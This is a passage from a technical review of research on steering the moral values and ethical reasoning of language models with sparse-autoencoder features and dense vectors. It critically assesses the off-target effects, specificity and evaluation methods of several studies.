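For SAE edits in Llama, the graph is informative, with a gap of 28 points between the two groups. In Gemma the gap is only 6 points. In both models, about half of the values that should have stayed the same changed, partly because any difference in score counts as a change. A value with just over 20 questions has only about six in the test set, so one different answer is enough. Some values may also change easily under any edit, and predicting that these values will change would have been a useful control.

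In all four comparisons, the values that GPT-4o's graph predicted would change did so less often than the others. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' values are structured differently from human values. This is weak evidence for that, because the reference graph was one language model's answer to a prompt and covered several traits that Schwartz's theory doesn't include.

Kang and colleagues' main evidence that SAE edits are precise is a count of how many values each edit moved. SAE edits moved an average of 4.3 values in Gemma and 4.2 in Llama, while role prompts moved 14.6 and 7.7. But role prompts should be expected to move many values, because each describes a whole person. A fairer comparison would be with instructions that define one value and tell the model to favour or disfavour it. They tested such instructions, but compared only the effects on the target value. SAE features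 were better at raising values in Gemma and lowering them in Llama, and the instructions were better in the other two cases.

The counts are also hard to reconcile with the rates in the table. If every feature changed about 4.3 of the 17 values, then after one value had changed, any other would change about 21% of the time. The reported rates are at least twice that, so a few features may have changed most of the values while many changed almost none. That explanation doesn't work for role prompts in Gemma, where an average of 14.6 out of 17 implies that other values change roughly 85% of the time, well above the reported 56% and 69%. The researchers therefore probably computed the counts and the rates in different ways.

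Kang and colleagues chose features that respond to the words "your values", a phrase that introduces every question, so their experiment mostly doesn't test specificity. They didn't choose any feature because it represents achievement or empathy, but matched features to values afterwards by their effects. The experiment therefore can't show whether a feature labelled "empathy" would change empathy more than neighbouring values. They also didn't amplify randomly chosen features for comparison, and multiplying activations by 100 increases the more active features by a larger amount.

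Several checks suggest that the edits changed more than isolated answers. The model's thought contradicted its yes or no about as often after steering as before (20% against 18% in Gemma, and 15% both times in Llama). Within a value, roughly one in five of the questions that changed moved the wrong way. The researchers also compared the shares of roles that each feature raised, lowered or left unchanged in the training and test data, and found average cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.99 per feature. That measure is lenient, because the similarity would still be about 0.985 if a feature raised 10% of roles and lowered 10% in training but raised 20% and lowered none in the test.

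### Features chosen by their labels in Claude 3 Sonnet

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), started from 29 labelled features in the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues had trained for Claude 3 Sonnet. The labels concerned social bias, political ideology, neutrality and related topics. The researchers added each feature's direction at strengths from −20 to 20 on the study's own scale, which does not measure strength relative to the residual stream.

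At steering strengths between −5 and 5, accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, stayed close to normal for almost all the features, but it fell steeply beyond that range. The *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using a feature for awareness of gender bias. The unsteered model completed the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" several times, using both "he" and "she". At a strength of 5, it wrote "she" and added a comment on the history of nursing. At 12, it wrote about schoolteachers instead of continuing the sentence.

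Even within the usable range, the features had large off-target effects. Moving the "pro-life" feature from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion choices by 50 percentage points. It also raised anti-immigration choices by 21.6 points, while a feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers raised them by only 3.9. The gender-bias feature increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13% on BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes. Anthropic suggests that the gender-bias feature may make the model overemphasize gender, and notes that automated labels describe a feature's topic but not necessarily the direction of its effect.

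Prompts had similar side effects. When Durmus and colleagues replaced a prompt describing general support for abortion rights with one describing general opposition, anti-abortion choices rose from 12.8% to 83.0% and anti-immigration choices rose from 16.3% to 51.45%. The anti-immigration shift was about half the size of the anti-abortion shift, compared with 43% for the pro-life feature, so by this rough measure the feature was only slightly more specific than a prompt.

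Steering with either of two features, "Neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives", tended to lower bias scores in all nine BBQ categories, a broad effect that the researchers welcomed. At a strength of 5, the "multiple perspectives" feature cut age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without reducing accuracy, while the neutrality feature slightly reduced it. A separate feature for political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion choices from 32% to 50%. Anthropic interprets 50% as neutral, but a model choosing at random between two options would also score 50%.

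All of these tests were multiple-choice, but off-target effects also appear in free text. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes feature steering in a model that writes reports on medical images. Steering produced more off-target changes than on-target ones, partly because some unsteered reports were so vague that any added detail counted as a change.

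### Side effects that a theory of values would predict

Opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often go together in political writing. If a model has learned this association, changing a feature for one may also move the other, even if the SAE has separated the two. Schwartz's theory of values offers predictions about which side effects to expect, because it arranges values on a circle with compatible values close together and conflicting ones opposite.

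*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian et al., 2026) tested this with a 20-value version of the circle. Each step is 18 degrees, so the predicted similarity between two values k steps apart is cos(18° × k), which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 at five steps and −1 for opposites. The researchers built a steering vector for each value, subtracted the average of all 20 from each, and compared the cosines between the vectors with these predictions. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlation was 0.46 for dense vectors and 0.51 for vectors built in an SAE's feature space. It was 0.03 to 0.12 for three methods that optimize a vector directly for the desired answers.

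They then steered towards each value and measured the effect on the other 19 in held-out two-option questions. They subtracted the average effect of that vector and the average change in that target value from each result. This correction, which Kang and colleagues did not make, removes the influence of values that change easily. The remaining effects of the dense and SAE-based vectors followed the circle, with compatible values gaining and opposing ones losing. The optimized vectors showed almost no such pattern, although in Qwen they improved the target value nearly as much as the other vectors did. In Llama-3.1-8B, they improved the target value by only 6 to 7.5 points, compared with 17.6 for dense vectors and 19.9 for SAE-based ones.

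Some of the match with Schwartz's theory probably comes from the data. The vectors are based mostly on arguments that annotators could tag with several values, so the vectors for two related values may share source texts. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with as many single-value arguments as they could find, about half of the total. The correlation in Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAE-based vectors and from 0.46 to 0.32 for dense ones. It also fell for the unsteered activations, from 0.22 to 0.12, so the steering vectors still followed Schwartz's circle better than the activations.

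This result conflicts with the failure of GPT-4o's graph less than it seems to, because the two studies used different methods and models. Abootorabi and colleagues aimed each vector at a named Schwartz value and recorded the direction of every change, whereas Kang and colleagues used features with no assigned value and counted changes regardless of direction. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation was only 0.33 for SAE-based vectors, while for dense vectors it rose steadily with model size, from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 at 9 billion. Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, likewise found that correlations between values are more alike in large models from different families than in small models from the same family. A value graph from a 2-billion-parameter model may therefore apply poorly to other models.

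### Predicting side effects before an edit

Measuring side effects for every feature in a dictionary is expensive. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether cheap statistics about a feature could identify the cleaner ones in advance. The study covers 300 features in each of four models. For each feature, Duan added the decoder direction to the last token of various Wikipedia excerpts and recorded the change in the scores for every possible next token. Calling this change Δᵢ in excerpt i and its average Δ̄, the two measures are:

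stability = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)

collateral spread = (average number of later SAE features that move by more than 0.05) / (average length of Δᵢ)

Stability is 1 if the edit always pushes the output in the same direction. Dividing the collateral count by the length of Δᵢ keeps a feature from appearing to have few side effects just because it has little effect overall.

Duan then predicted both from statistics that require no steering. "Decoder crowding" is how close the feature's direction lies to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. The "direct-logit footprint" is how strongly the direction would change token scores if it skipped all later layers. Other statistics describe the feature's encoder and which features fire alongside it. The reasoning behind these statistics is geometric. For a small edit of size α along direction d, a later feature j changes by about α(gⱼ · d), where gⱼ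 is the direction that feature is most sensitive to. A direction in a crowded region is likely to overlap with many gⱼ, so an edit along it is likely to change many later features.

| Model | Correlation with measured stability | Correlation with collateral count | Stability, predicted clean / messy | Collateral per unit of effect, predicted clean / messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.54 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
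| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.71* |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.17 / 0.21* | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.22 / 0.21* | 0.21 / 0.28 |

*An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant. The last two columns come from held-out features and new excerpts, and use a version of stability that ignores sign.*

The predictions beat a baseline that used only how often a feature fires, by 0.19 on average in Gemma and by 0.39 to 0.45 in the other models. In Llama, the features that Duan predicted to be clean disturbed about a quarter fewer later features per unit of effect than those predicted to be messy, but they were no more stable. Screening improved both measures only in GPT-2-small.

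The best single predictor differed too. It was crowding in GPT-2-small and the size of the encoder weights in Gemma, while the direct-logit footprint best predicted collateral in both Pythia and Llama. Differences between the dictionaries explain some of this, because a statistic is informative only if it varies between features. Decoder directions vary in length only in Llama's dictionary, so length can be a predictor only there. Llama's features also differ most in their direct-logit footprints. Gemma's directions are the least crowded (0.18, against 0.39 in GPT-2-small), but far more features fire together in its dictionary. Duan treats these contrasts as context rather than proof, since the four settings differ in both model and type of SAE. In a more controlled test, Duan kept Llama and replaced its dictionary of 32,000 features with one of 128,000. The statistics still predicted side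 effects, but the benefit of screening moved from collateral to stability and became less reliable. A screening rule therefore has to be refitted for each dictionary.

For moral edits, the main limitation is edit strength. Duan added one unit of each direction. At the residual-stream norms that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured, a vector of length 1 is about 0.1% of the norm in Gemma-2-2B and 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. Yu and colleagues used strengths of up to 20%, and the linear approximation may well fail for edits that large. In GPT-2-small, doubling the strength removed the significant difference in collateral between clean and messy features. Another limitation is that the collateral measure counts other SAE features, which are not the same as other values.

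The low stability scores in the two larger models may matter more than the screening results. Scores of about 0.2 mean that the effect of adding a feature in one excerpt had little in common with its average effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem when removing features from Gemma-2-2B. The study covered features involved in recalling which country a city is in, using three types of SAE. Only 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 features shifted the output in one consistent direction when removed. Many others followed no pattern that the method could classify. If moral features behave similarly, a side effect measured on one questionnaire may be absent or reversed in another setting.

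*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) describes a method for building a steering vector that activates a desired SAE feature and changes the others as little as possible. The method learns a linear relationship between steering vectors and the SAE features that become more or less active in the text the steered model writes. Because a single linear relationship can capture only typical effects, the method would be least useful for features whose effects depend strongly on context.

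## Setting a chosen mix of utilitarian and deontological reasoning

In the edits described so far, researchers push a value up or down and then measure how far it moved. *Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) instead describes a method that lets the user specify a target mix, for example 80% deontology and 20% utilitarianism. Two earlier studies tried the simpler task of making a model more or less utilitarian.

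### Early attempts

Tlaie (2024), in *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, introduced a method called SARA (similarity-based activation steering with repulsion and attraction) and tested it on Gemma-2B. It compares the model's activations on three prompts: the dilemma itself, a sentence saying that only duties matter, and one saying that only consequences matter. The prompts differ in length, so SARA first compresses the three sets of activations to the same size with singular value decomposition, a standard way of summarizing a matrix. To steer towards duty, it then computes for each neuron

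λ = (similarity to the duty prompt) − (similarity to the consequence prompt)

and multiplies the neuron's activation by 1 + λ. With similarities of 0.6 and 0.2, the activation grows by 40%. SARA therefore rescales what the dilemma has already produced, whereas a dense vector adds the same direction to every prompt.

Commenters on Tlaie's forum post, *Introducing SARA*, doubted that the compressed activations would keep their meaning, and one called the procedure arbitrary. A more definite problem is that the decomposition determines each compressed column only up to its sign. Flipping a sign changes the similarities, so λ depends partly on signs that the software sets arbitrarily.

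The test used one dilemma, in which someone learns that a parent has committed a crime. Tlaie sampled five answers for each of the model's 18 layers and had GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus classify each one by ethical school. Steering towards either theory produced more answers classified under it, mainly when applied in early or late layers. In the published example, the model still recommended reporting the parent but gave different reasons. The utilitarian answer in the forum post cites "protection of human rights", which sounds more deontological than utilitarian.

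The second study, *Do No Harm?* (2025), tested whether steering could change how far two 70-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and 3.3, accept harming some people to benefit a larger number. It used a programming interface from the interpretability company Goodfire. The interface runs on SAEs, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, so the edits were feature steering. Goodfire had retired the interface by February 2026, according to an update to its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, but researchers should still be able to repeat the Llama 3.3 experiments with the published SAE.

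The researchers steered 59 features that responded most to words such as "moral", "altruism" and "dignity", and used the models' logits to measure agreement on a scale from 1 to 7. A feature's label was a poor guide to the effect of steering it. Before steering, the models averaged between 2 and 3 on questions about instrumental harm, where people average about 4. Steering changed these answers less than answers about helping everyone equally, and it changed Llama 3.3's answers less than Llama 3.1's.

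The researchers interpret the resistance as a sign of deeply embedded principles against harm, but the model's confidence could explain much of it. An edit that multiplies a rating's odds by e (about 2.72) raises its probability from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%. Llama 3.3 was the more confident model, so its average ratings should move less even if the edit has the same effect on the underlying scores.

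The answers to the reversed questions are also evidence against the idea that the model answers from deep principles. In one original item, it is permissible to humiliate someone publicly to stop them harming countless innocents, and in the reversed version, it is morally necessary to risk that harm rather than humiliate the person. Anyone who rejects the first statement should accept the second, but Llama 3.3 leaned towards rejecting both versions of most items. Steering also changed its answers more on the reversed versions. The model may tend to disagree with any statement that endorses a harm.

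### Finding and gating the pathways

Yuan and colleagues edited individual network units and dense directions, without an SAE, in three older chat models (Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and Yi-1.5-6B-Chat). In each transformer layer, attention heads carry information from one token to another, and a feed-forward network then passes each token's vector through thousands of units. If some heads contribute to both utilitarian and deontological reasoning, but different units are used for each, cutting the link from those heads to one theory's units should favour the other theory.

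The researchers found the heads using ETHICS, a benchmark of labelled moral questions. They trained a linear model on each head's output to predict the labels of 18,200 deontology items, and another for 13,700 utilitarianism items. In Llama-2, they kept the heads whose linear models gave predictions with a rank correlation of at least 0.40 with the true labels. The deontology items ask whether an act is acceptable, and the utilitarianism items ask which of two situations is more pleasant. A head could do well on both by encoding whether something good or bad is happening, without representing either theory.

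To find the units, they took the direction in the residual stream that raises the probability of the first token of "deontology", and did the same for "utilitarianism". They computed the dot product of each direction with every unit's input weights and kept the units that scored well above the layer's average. In Llama-2, the cutoff was half a standard deviation above that average. A layer counts as a branch point if it has at least one shared head and its two sets of units overlap by less than a threshold.

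The threshold was 1, so a layer counts as a branch point unless its two sets of units are identical. This makes 25 of Llama-2's 32 layers branch points, which is not very localized. On average, the sets contain 30.6% and 30.3% of a layer's units, with 9.9% in both, close to the 9.3% expected for two random sets of those sizes. The units for two arbitrary words might diverge just as much, and repeating the experiment with such words would show whether the moral terms matter.

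At each branch point, the researchers compute what the feed-forward network would have received without the shared heads. Units that belong only to the unwanted theory take their values from this altered input, and all other units run as usual. The unwanted units therefore stay on but lose what the shared heads added in that layer. This gating alone had large effects:

| Model | Unedited | Deontology units gated | Utilitarian units gated |
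|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 62.5% | 83.5% | 19.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 80.9% | 61.0% | 15.5% |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 58.1% | 89.1% | 15.8% |

*Average probability of the utilitarian label, as a share of the two labels' combined probability.*

When Yuan and colleagues gated Vicuna's deontology units, the model became about 20 percentage points less utilitarian, the opposite of the intended effect, though they describe this as a "milder response."

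### From two directions to an exact update

Gating offers only two settings. For intermediate ones, Yuan and colleagues ran each model on 14,167 everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" under both kinds of gating. At every branch point, they averaged the residual stream over each answer's tokens. They then applied Common Spatial Patterns, a method from the analysis of brain recordings, to find the directions w that make this ratio largest and smallest:

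(variance along w with deontology gated) / (variance along w with utilitarianism gated)

The utilitarian direction u is the one with the largest ratio, and the deontological direction d is the one with the smallest. If a direction has a variance of 9 in the first condition and 1 in the second, its ratio is 9. A direction with a variance of 100 in both has a ratio of 1, so the method does not select directions that vary equally in the two conditions, however much they vary.

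Unlike the difference in means, Common Spatial Patterns subtracts each group's average and compares only the spread. Reversing w leaves the ratio unchanged, so the calculation doesn't show which way along u is more utilitarian. In layer 17 of Llama-2, projecting the activations onto the two directions separates the groups clearly, so the groups' averages also differ, at least in that layer.

Steering uses the projections u·h and d·h of the current residual stream h. A softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, converts them into two shares that sum to 1. For these to equal the chosen weights α_U and α_D, the edited stream h′ must satisfy

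k (d − u) · h′ = log(α_D / α_U)

where k is a scaling constant, equal to 1 for all three models. Writing a for d − u, the smallest edit that achieves this is

Δh = [(1/k) log(α_D / α_U) − a·h] / ‖a‖² × a

It is the smallest because any movement at right angles to a would lengthen the edit without changing a·h.

Suppose that a·h = 2 and ‖a‖² = 4, and that the user wants 0.8 deontology and 0.2 utilitarianism. Then

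Δh = (log 4 − 2) / 4 × a ≈ −0.153a

The user asked for 80% deontology, but the share before the edit was e² / (e² + 1), or 88%, so the edit moves away from deontology. After the edit, a·h′ is 2 − 0.153 × 4 ≈ 1.39, which is log 4. The researchers add a small constant to both weights because the logarithm would be infinite for a weight of exactly 0 or 1.

The method applies the update at every branch point for every generated token, so the size of the change varies from token to token. But the final value of a·h′ depends only on the chosen weights, so the update is a dense counterpart of clamping an SAE feature. If one dilemma involves a solemn promise and another a trivial favour, the edit erases any difference between them along a.

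The formula guarantees the chosen utilitarian and deontological shares at the edited layer. Later layers still process the edited activations, so only an experiment can show whether the model's answers follow the same percentages.

### How closely the output follows the setting

The test used 495 further Reddit dilemmas, summarized by GPT-4o-mini. For each one, the model had to give a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable, then explain it in one sentence beginning "From a deontology perspective" or "From a utilitarianism perspective". One measure was the share of answers that named utilitarianism. The other was a logit readout right after "From a", which compared the probabilities of the first tokens of "deontology" and "utilitarianism". The two measures differed by about one percentage point on average.

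The researchers tried eleven settings, from 0% to 100% utilitarian. The table gives the average gap between the setting and the logit readout.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues' full method | 2.2 points | 4.7 points |
| Steering one layer, with directions from explicit prompts | 9.7 | 16.3 |
| Steering the most predictive attention heads | 10.7 | 16.0 |
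| Percentages stated in the prompt | 15.1 | 17.4 |

For Yi-1.5, the gap was 8.6 points, with a worst case of 20 points at the 50% setting. For Vicuna, the update alone couldn't distinguish settings above 50% from those below, so the researchers gated the less-wanted theory first. The cutoffs for heads and units differ between models, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose them. If they tuned the cutoffs on the test dilemmas, the reported gaps are too small.

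Replacing parts of the method made it much worse in Llama-2. The average gap was 38.7 points when directions were taken from explicit prompts and applied at every branch point, and 10.3 points when directions from gating were applied only at layer 17. On six settings, Common Spatial Patterns had an average gap of 1.8 points, compared with 23 for partial least squares and 47 for another alternative. For two groups, the first partial least squares direction is the difference in means.

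The comparison with prompting is less fair. The prompt states the two weights and then says "Break close cases in favor of the higher-weight framework". Someone told to weigh utilitarianism at 70% would reasonably name it almost every time, and Llama-2 did so in about 91% of cases by the logit readout. The scoring counts this as a 21-point error, although the model arguably followed the instruction. At the extremes, where the instruction is clear, prompting gave 99.97% and 0.00% in Llama-2, slightly better than the full method's 98.8% and 1.2% and far better than gating alone. The new method's advantage is therefore in producing intermediate frequencies. A prompt that asked for those frequencies directly would be a better baseline.

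Yuan and colleagues also tested Llama-2 on DailyDilemmas, another collection of everyday moral problems. Across 200 problems, the utilitarian share differed from the target by an average of 6.1 points. It stayed within 4 points of the target at settings from 50% to 100%, but lowering the setting from 50% to 40% cut it from 53.5% to 22.7%. Replacing deontology with justice, another category in ETHICS, produced a similar drop and an average gap of 7.9 points. The researchers extracted new directions from 1,160 DailyDilemmas problems, so the result shows that the method works on a second dataset, but not whether the directions built on Reddit posts would work there unchanged.

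Yuan and colleagues tested the steered models for side effects on TriviaQA (factual questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and translation between English and French, choosing tasks that require generated text because the edit acts during generation. They plot the scores without giving figures, and report little loss at most settings but noticeable drops in Vicuna and Yi-1.5 as the setting approaches full deontology. GPT-4o rated the coherence of the steered answers at 4.9 out of 5 for Llama-2, 4.6 for Vicuna and 4.1 for Yi-1.5, but the researchers give no ratings for unsteered answers. The update also increased the time per token by 52% in Llama-2, 39% in Yi-1.5 and 15% in Vicuna, although the researchers call the overhead slight.

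### Reasoning or labelling

Both main measures record which theory's name the model writes, so an edit that changed only the name could score perfectly. The method also partly targets these names, because the researchers chose which units to gate by their alignment with the first tokens of "deontology" and "utilitarianism". The logit readout scores the same two tokens. The directions u and d come from the gated models, so they may inherit this preference for a word.

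The answer format puts the verdict before the explanation, so the theory named in the explanation may justify a decision the model has already made. Yuan and colleagues say that their "decision points" concern the perspective the model reasons from, not the verdict, and they don't report how steering changed the verdicts.

The format also does not allow mixed answers. An explanation that discusses both theories breaks the instructions, and the researchers exclude it from the count of named theories. Under gating, such answers and others in the wrong format made up about 1% of the total in Llama-2 but 11% to 15% in Yi-1.5. A setting of 70% therefore means that about 70% of answers name utilitarianism, not that each answer gives welfare 70% of the weight. Without steering, models often combine theories. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An,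 2026) found that, across six models, 55.4% to 57.7% of consecutive reasoning steps switched from one ethical framework to another.

In the human evaluation, paid annotators read 100 explanations from each of two models and judged whether each one matched the theory it named. They found a match in 81% of Llama-2's explanations and 85% of Vicuna's, so the label usually came with a suitable reason. If Llama-2's rate applies equally to both labels, and every mismatched explanation argues for the other theory, then a run with 80% utilitarian labels would contain 69% utilitarian reasons (0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.19). A run with only utilitarian labels would contain 81%.

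A language model that has just written "From a utilitarianism perspective" will usually continue with utilitarian reasoning, even without steering. The annotators also saw the label, and the evaluation included no explanations with deliberately swapped labels to detect annotators who agree too readily. A useful control would be to insert the label into an unsteered model's answer and let the model finish the sentence. If annotators found those explanations just as consistent, the steering would have contributed only the choice of label.

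The best evidence against a pure labelling effect comes from a smaller test on Llama-2. The researchers asked the steered model to choose between two principles, never violating rights or duties (A) and maximizing overall welfare (B), without naming either theory. Over 495 sampled answers per setting, the share of B answers differed from the setting by about 5 points on average. This suggests that the edit changes something connected to the content of the theories. But the test used only one question, with the letters always in the same order, and Gao and colleagues have shown that steering can act on the answer letters instead of the answers' meaning.

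Xu and Sun's free-text test does not depend on labels or letters. In the models they used, a direction separating the two theories, at its natural length, had only about a tenth of the effect of prompting.

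## Whether a vector named for an ethical theory delivers that theory

A vector meant to make a model reason like a Kantian might only make it moralize more, which could also raise its Kantian score. To distinguish these effects, Xu and Sun build a vector for a rival theory in the same way and check whether it has the same effect. They compare act utilitarianism with Kantian deontology, in which the test is whether everyone could act on the same rule and whether an act treats people merely as means. The two theories often support the same verdict for different reasons, so Xu and Sun score the reasons.

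### The competing-target test

The experiments use dense vectors in three assistant models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B). Xu and Sun built the vectors from 64 moral situations. Half came from *MoReBench* (2025), which also supplied the definitions of the theories, and half from MoralChoice, a set of scenarios with two possible actions. They gave the models each situation twice, once with a neutral instruction to decide and explain, and once with an instruction to apply a defined theory. The vector for each theory is the average difference between the two prompts in the residual stream, measured at the last prompt token after layer 20 of 32. The second instruction tells the model both to apply a theory and which theory to apply, so the vector contains both.

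The researchers then tested the vectors on eight held-out situations, adding them to the last token of the prompt and every token of the answer. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored each free-text answer for both theories. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for the standard the answer uses, applying that standard to the situation, and how well it supports the conclusion. Dividing the total by six gives a score from 0 to 1. An answer that only names a theory gets no credit for applying it.

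Two quantities follow from these scores:

selectivity = (change in the target theory's score) − (change in the rival theory's score)

specificity = (target theory's score under its own vector) − (target theory's score under the rival's vector)

In one published example, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can either follow school policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's unsteered answer scored 5/6 for both Kantian deontology and utilitarianism. An instruction to apply Kantian deontology raised the Kantian score to 1 and lowered the utilitarian score to 0. Selectivity, the change in the target theory's score minus the change in the other's, was therefore (1 − 5/6) − (0 − 5/6) = 1. With either the Kantian or the utilitarian vector, both scores stayed at 5/6, so selectivity was 0.

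Random vectors, the usual control, cannot replace the rival theory's vector, because they lack whatever general push towards ethical reasoning the two theory vectors share. For this reason, Xu and Sun argue that earlier work on moral steering lacked the right control. They also average the specificity over the two theories. Suppose both vectors only encourage ethical reasoning in general, but the Kantian vector raises both scores by 0.10 and the utilitarian vector raises both by 0.04. The Kantian specificity is then 0.06, which on its own would suggest a small theory-specific effect, but the utilitarian specificity is −0.06, so the average is zero.

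With only eight situations, failing to find a difference would be weak evidence that none exists. Xu and Sun therefore use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out a difference of at least 1/12 (half a rubric point), the smallest they consider worth having. They classify a pair of vectors as below this margin if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its average specificity is under 1/12 and a second, exact test gives the same result. They classify it as specific to the theories if the average is at least 1/12 and reliably above zero. Any other result is undetermined. Prompting is the positive control, because if explicit instructions also failed to separate the scores, the problem might be the scoring rather than the vectors.

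### Prompting separated the theories and steering did not

On the held-out situations, prompting had an average selectivity of 0.74 to 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. In the main experiment, all 18 steering configurations (three ways of computing the vectors, two doses and three models) were below the margin, and the largest upper bound was about 0.05. The three ways of computing the vectors barely count as separate tests, since they produced almost the same directions. Xu and Sun repeated one configuration on 24 further situations. Pooled over all 32 situations, its average specificity was 0.021 in Llama, 0.012 in OLMo and 0.001 in Qwen.

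In many cases, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced identical answers, which no judge could score differently. At the smaller dose, this happened in 20% of cases in Llama, 19% in OLMo and 59% in Qwen. At the larger dose, the shares were 5%, 8% and 31%. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of the identical answers differed from the unsteered one, so both vectors had changed the text in the same way. In Qwen, most of them matched the unsteered answer.

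The main experiment is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests, because the edits were small. The larger dose was 20% of the residual stream's norm in Llama, 11% in OLMo and 5% in Qwen. This was between a sixth and a half of the vectors' natural length, which is the average distance that the theory instruction itself moves the activation. In 14 of 15 comparisons, the total change in the two scores was below 1/12, which left almost no room for a difference of that size, and a vector with no effect would also pass the equivalence test easily.

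The runs at the natural length and at twice that length are more informative. Xu and Sun also ran them with vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built in the same way, to check that the method can detect a specific vector.

| Model | Prompting, theories | Theory vectors, natural length | Theory vectors, doubled | Prompting, tones | Tone vectors, natural length | Tone vectors, doubled |
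|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.28* |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.14* | 0.78 | 0.17* | 0.22* |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.11* | 0.28* |

*Average specificity for the vectors and average selectivity for prompting. An asterisk marks pairs of vectors that reached the 1/12 margin.*

At double length, the two tone vectors had distinct effects in every model, recovering a quarter to four tenths of the effect of prompting for a tone. The theory vectors had distinct effects only in OLMo, where both lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian vector more so, and quality fell beyond the limits Xu and Sun had set. The other theory results in the table are small but imprecise. Only Llama's result at the natural length rules out a specificity of 1/12, and the other four are inconclusive. The theory vectors therefore seem far less specific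 than prompts, and less specific than tone vectors at double length, but these results don't show that they are interchangeable at every dose. Tone is probably also easier to steer, since optimism and pessimism are opposites and show in individual words.

On the four development situations used to choose settings, three configurations of Kantian or utilitarian vectors raised their own theory's score by about 0.09 or 0.10 and passed Xu and Sun's checks on quality and refusals. On the held-out situations, the same three configurations lowered that score by 0.02 to 0.07. The development results alone would have wrongly suggested that these vectors worked.

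The scoring is the weakest part of the design because no human checked it. Claude Opus 4.6 rescored part of the data and agreed with the main judge about which controls were specific, but the two models' scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34 for Kantianism and at 0.43 to 0.68 for utilitarianism. Claude's Kantian scores were also 0.26 to 0.39 lower on average. In the cheating example, the main judge gave 5/6 for both theories to an answer that discusses fairness, due process and good educational practice without using either theory. Scores this high leave a vector little room to raise them, so most of the separation has to come from lowering the rival theory's score. Prompting lowered it easily, which is somewhat reassuring.

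### Shared and specific components

The geometry of the vectors helps to explain the result without relying on any judge. Xu and Sun split the Kantian vector v_K and the utilitarian vector v_U into a shared component s and a specific component d:

s = (v_K + v_U) / 2

d = (v_K − v_U) / 2

so that v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d. If both vectors have length r and the cosine between them is c, then

‖v_K − v_U‖² = r² + r² − 2r²c = 2r²(1 − c)

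and, since d is half of this difference,

‖d‖² = r²(1 − c) / 2

The specific component's share of the squared length is therefore (1 − c)/2. When the lengths are equal, s and d are at right angles, so the shared component makes up the rest. With a cosine of 0.875, the specific share is 0.125/2, or 6.25%, and d is a quarter as long as the full vector. If small edits have proportional effects, the full vector separates the theories a quarter as well as an edit of the same size along d alone.

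Vectors for different theories had cosines of 0.90 in Llama and Qwen and 0.85 in OLMo, which leaves 5% to 8% for the component specific to each theory. The tone vectors had cosines of 0.2 to 0.5, which leaves 25% to 40%. Changing the theory also altered a vector less than changing incidental details of how it was built. Two vectors for the same theory had a cosine of only 0.70 to 0.84 when one was built with the instruction before the situation and the other with the instruction after it, and 0.65 to 0.82 when they were built from different collections of situations.

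To find out what the shared component represents, the researchers recorded activations under further instructions. One instruction was to apply an ethical framework, without naming any. Another included a non-moral paragraph as long as the definitions of the theories, to test whether the vectors reflected only the extra text. At every layer, the shared component was closer to the vector for the unnamed framework than to the one for the non-moral paragraph. Vectors for three more theories, Aristotelian virtue ethics and two kinds of contract theory, also contained it. Steering with the vector for the non-moral paragraph left both scores unchanged. Vectors built from instructions that only named a theory worked much like those built from full definitions.

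Xu and Sun conclude that the shared component represents a request to apply some framework, though "ethical" may be too narrow a description of that framework. Instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective also shared a large component, and its cosine with the ethical one was about 0.7, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for the two tones. The vectors may mostly encode an instruction to argue from a stated point of view, with little information about which one.

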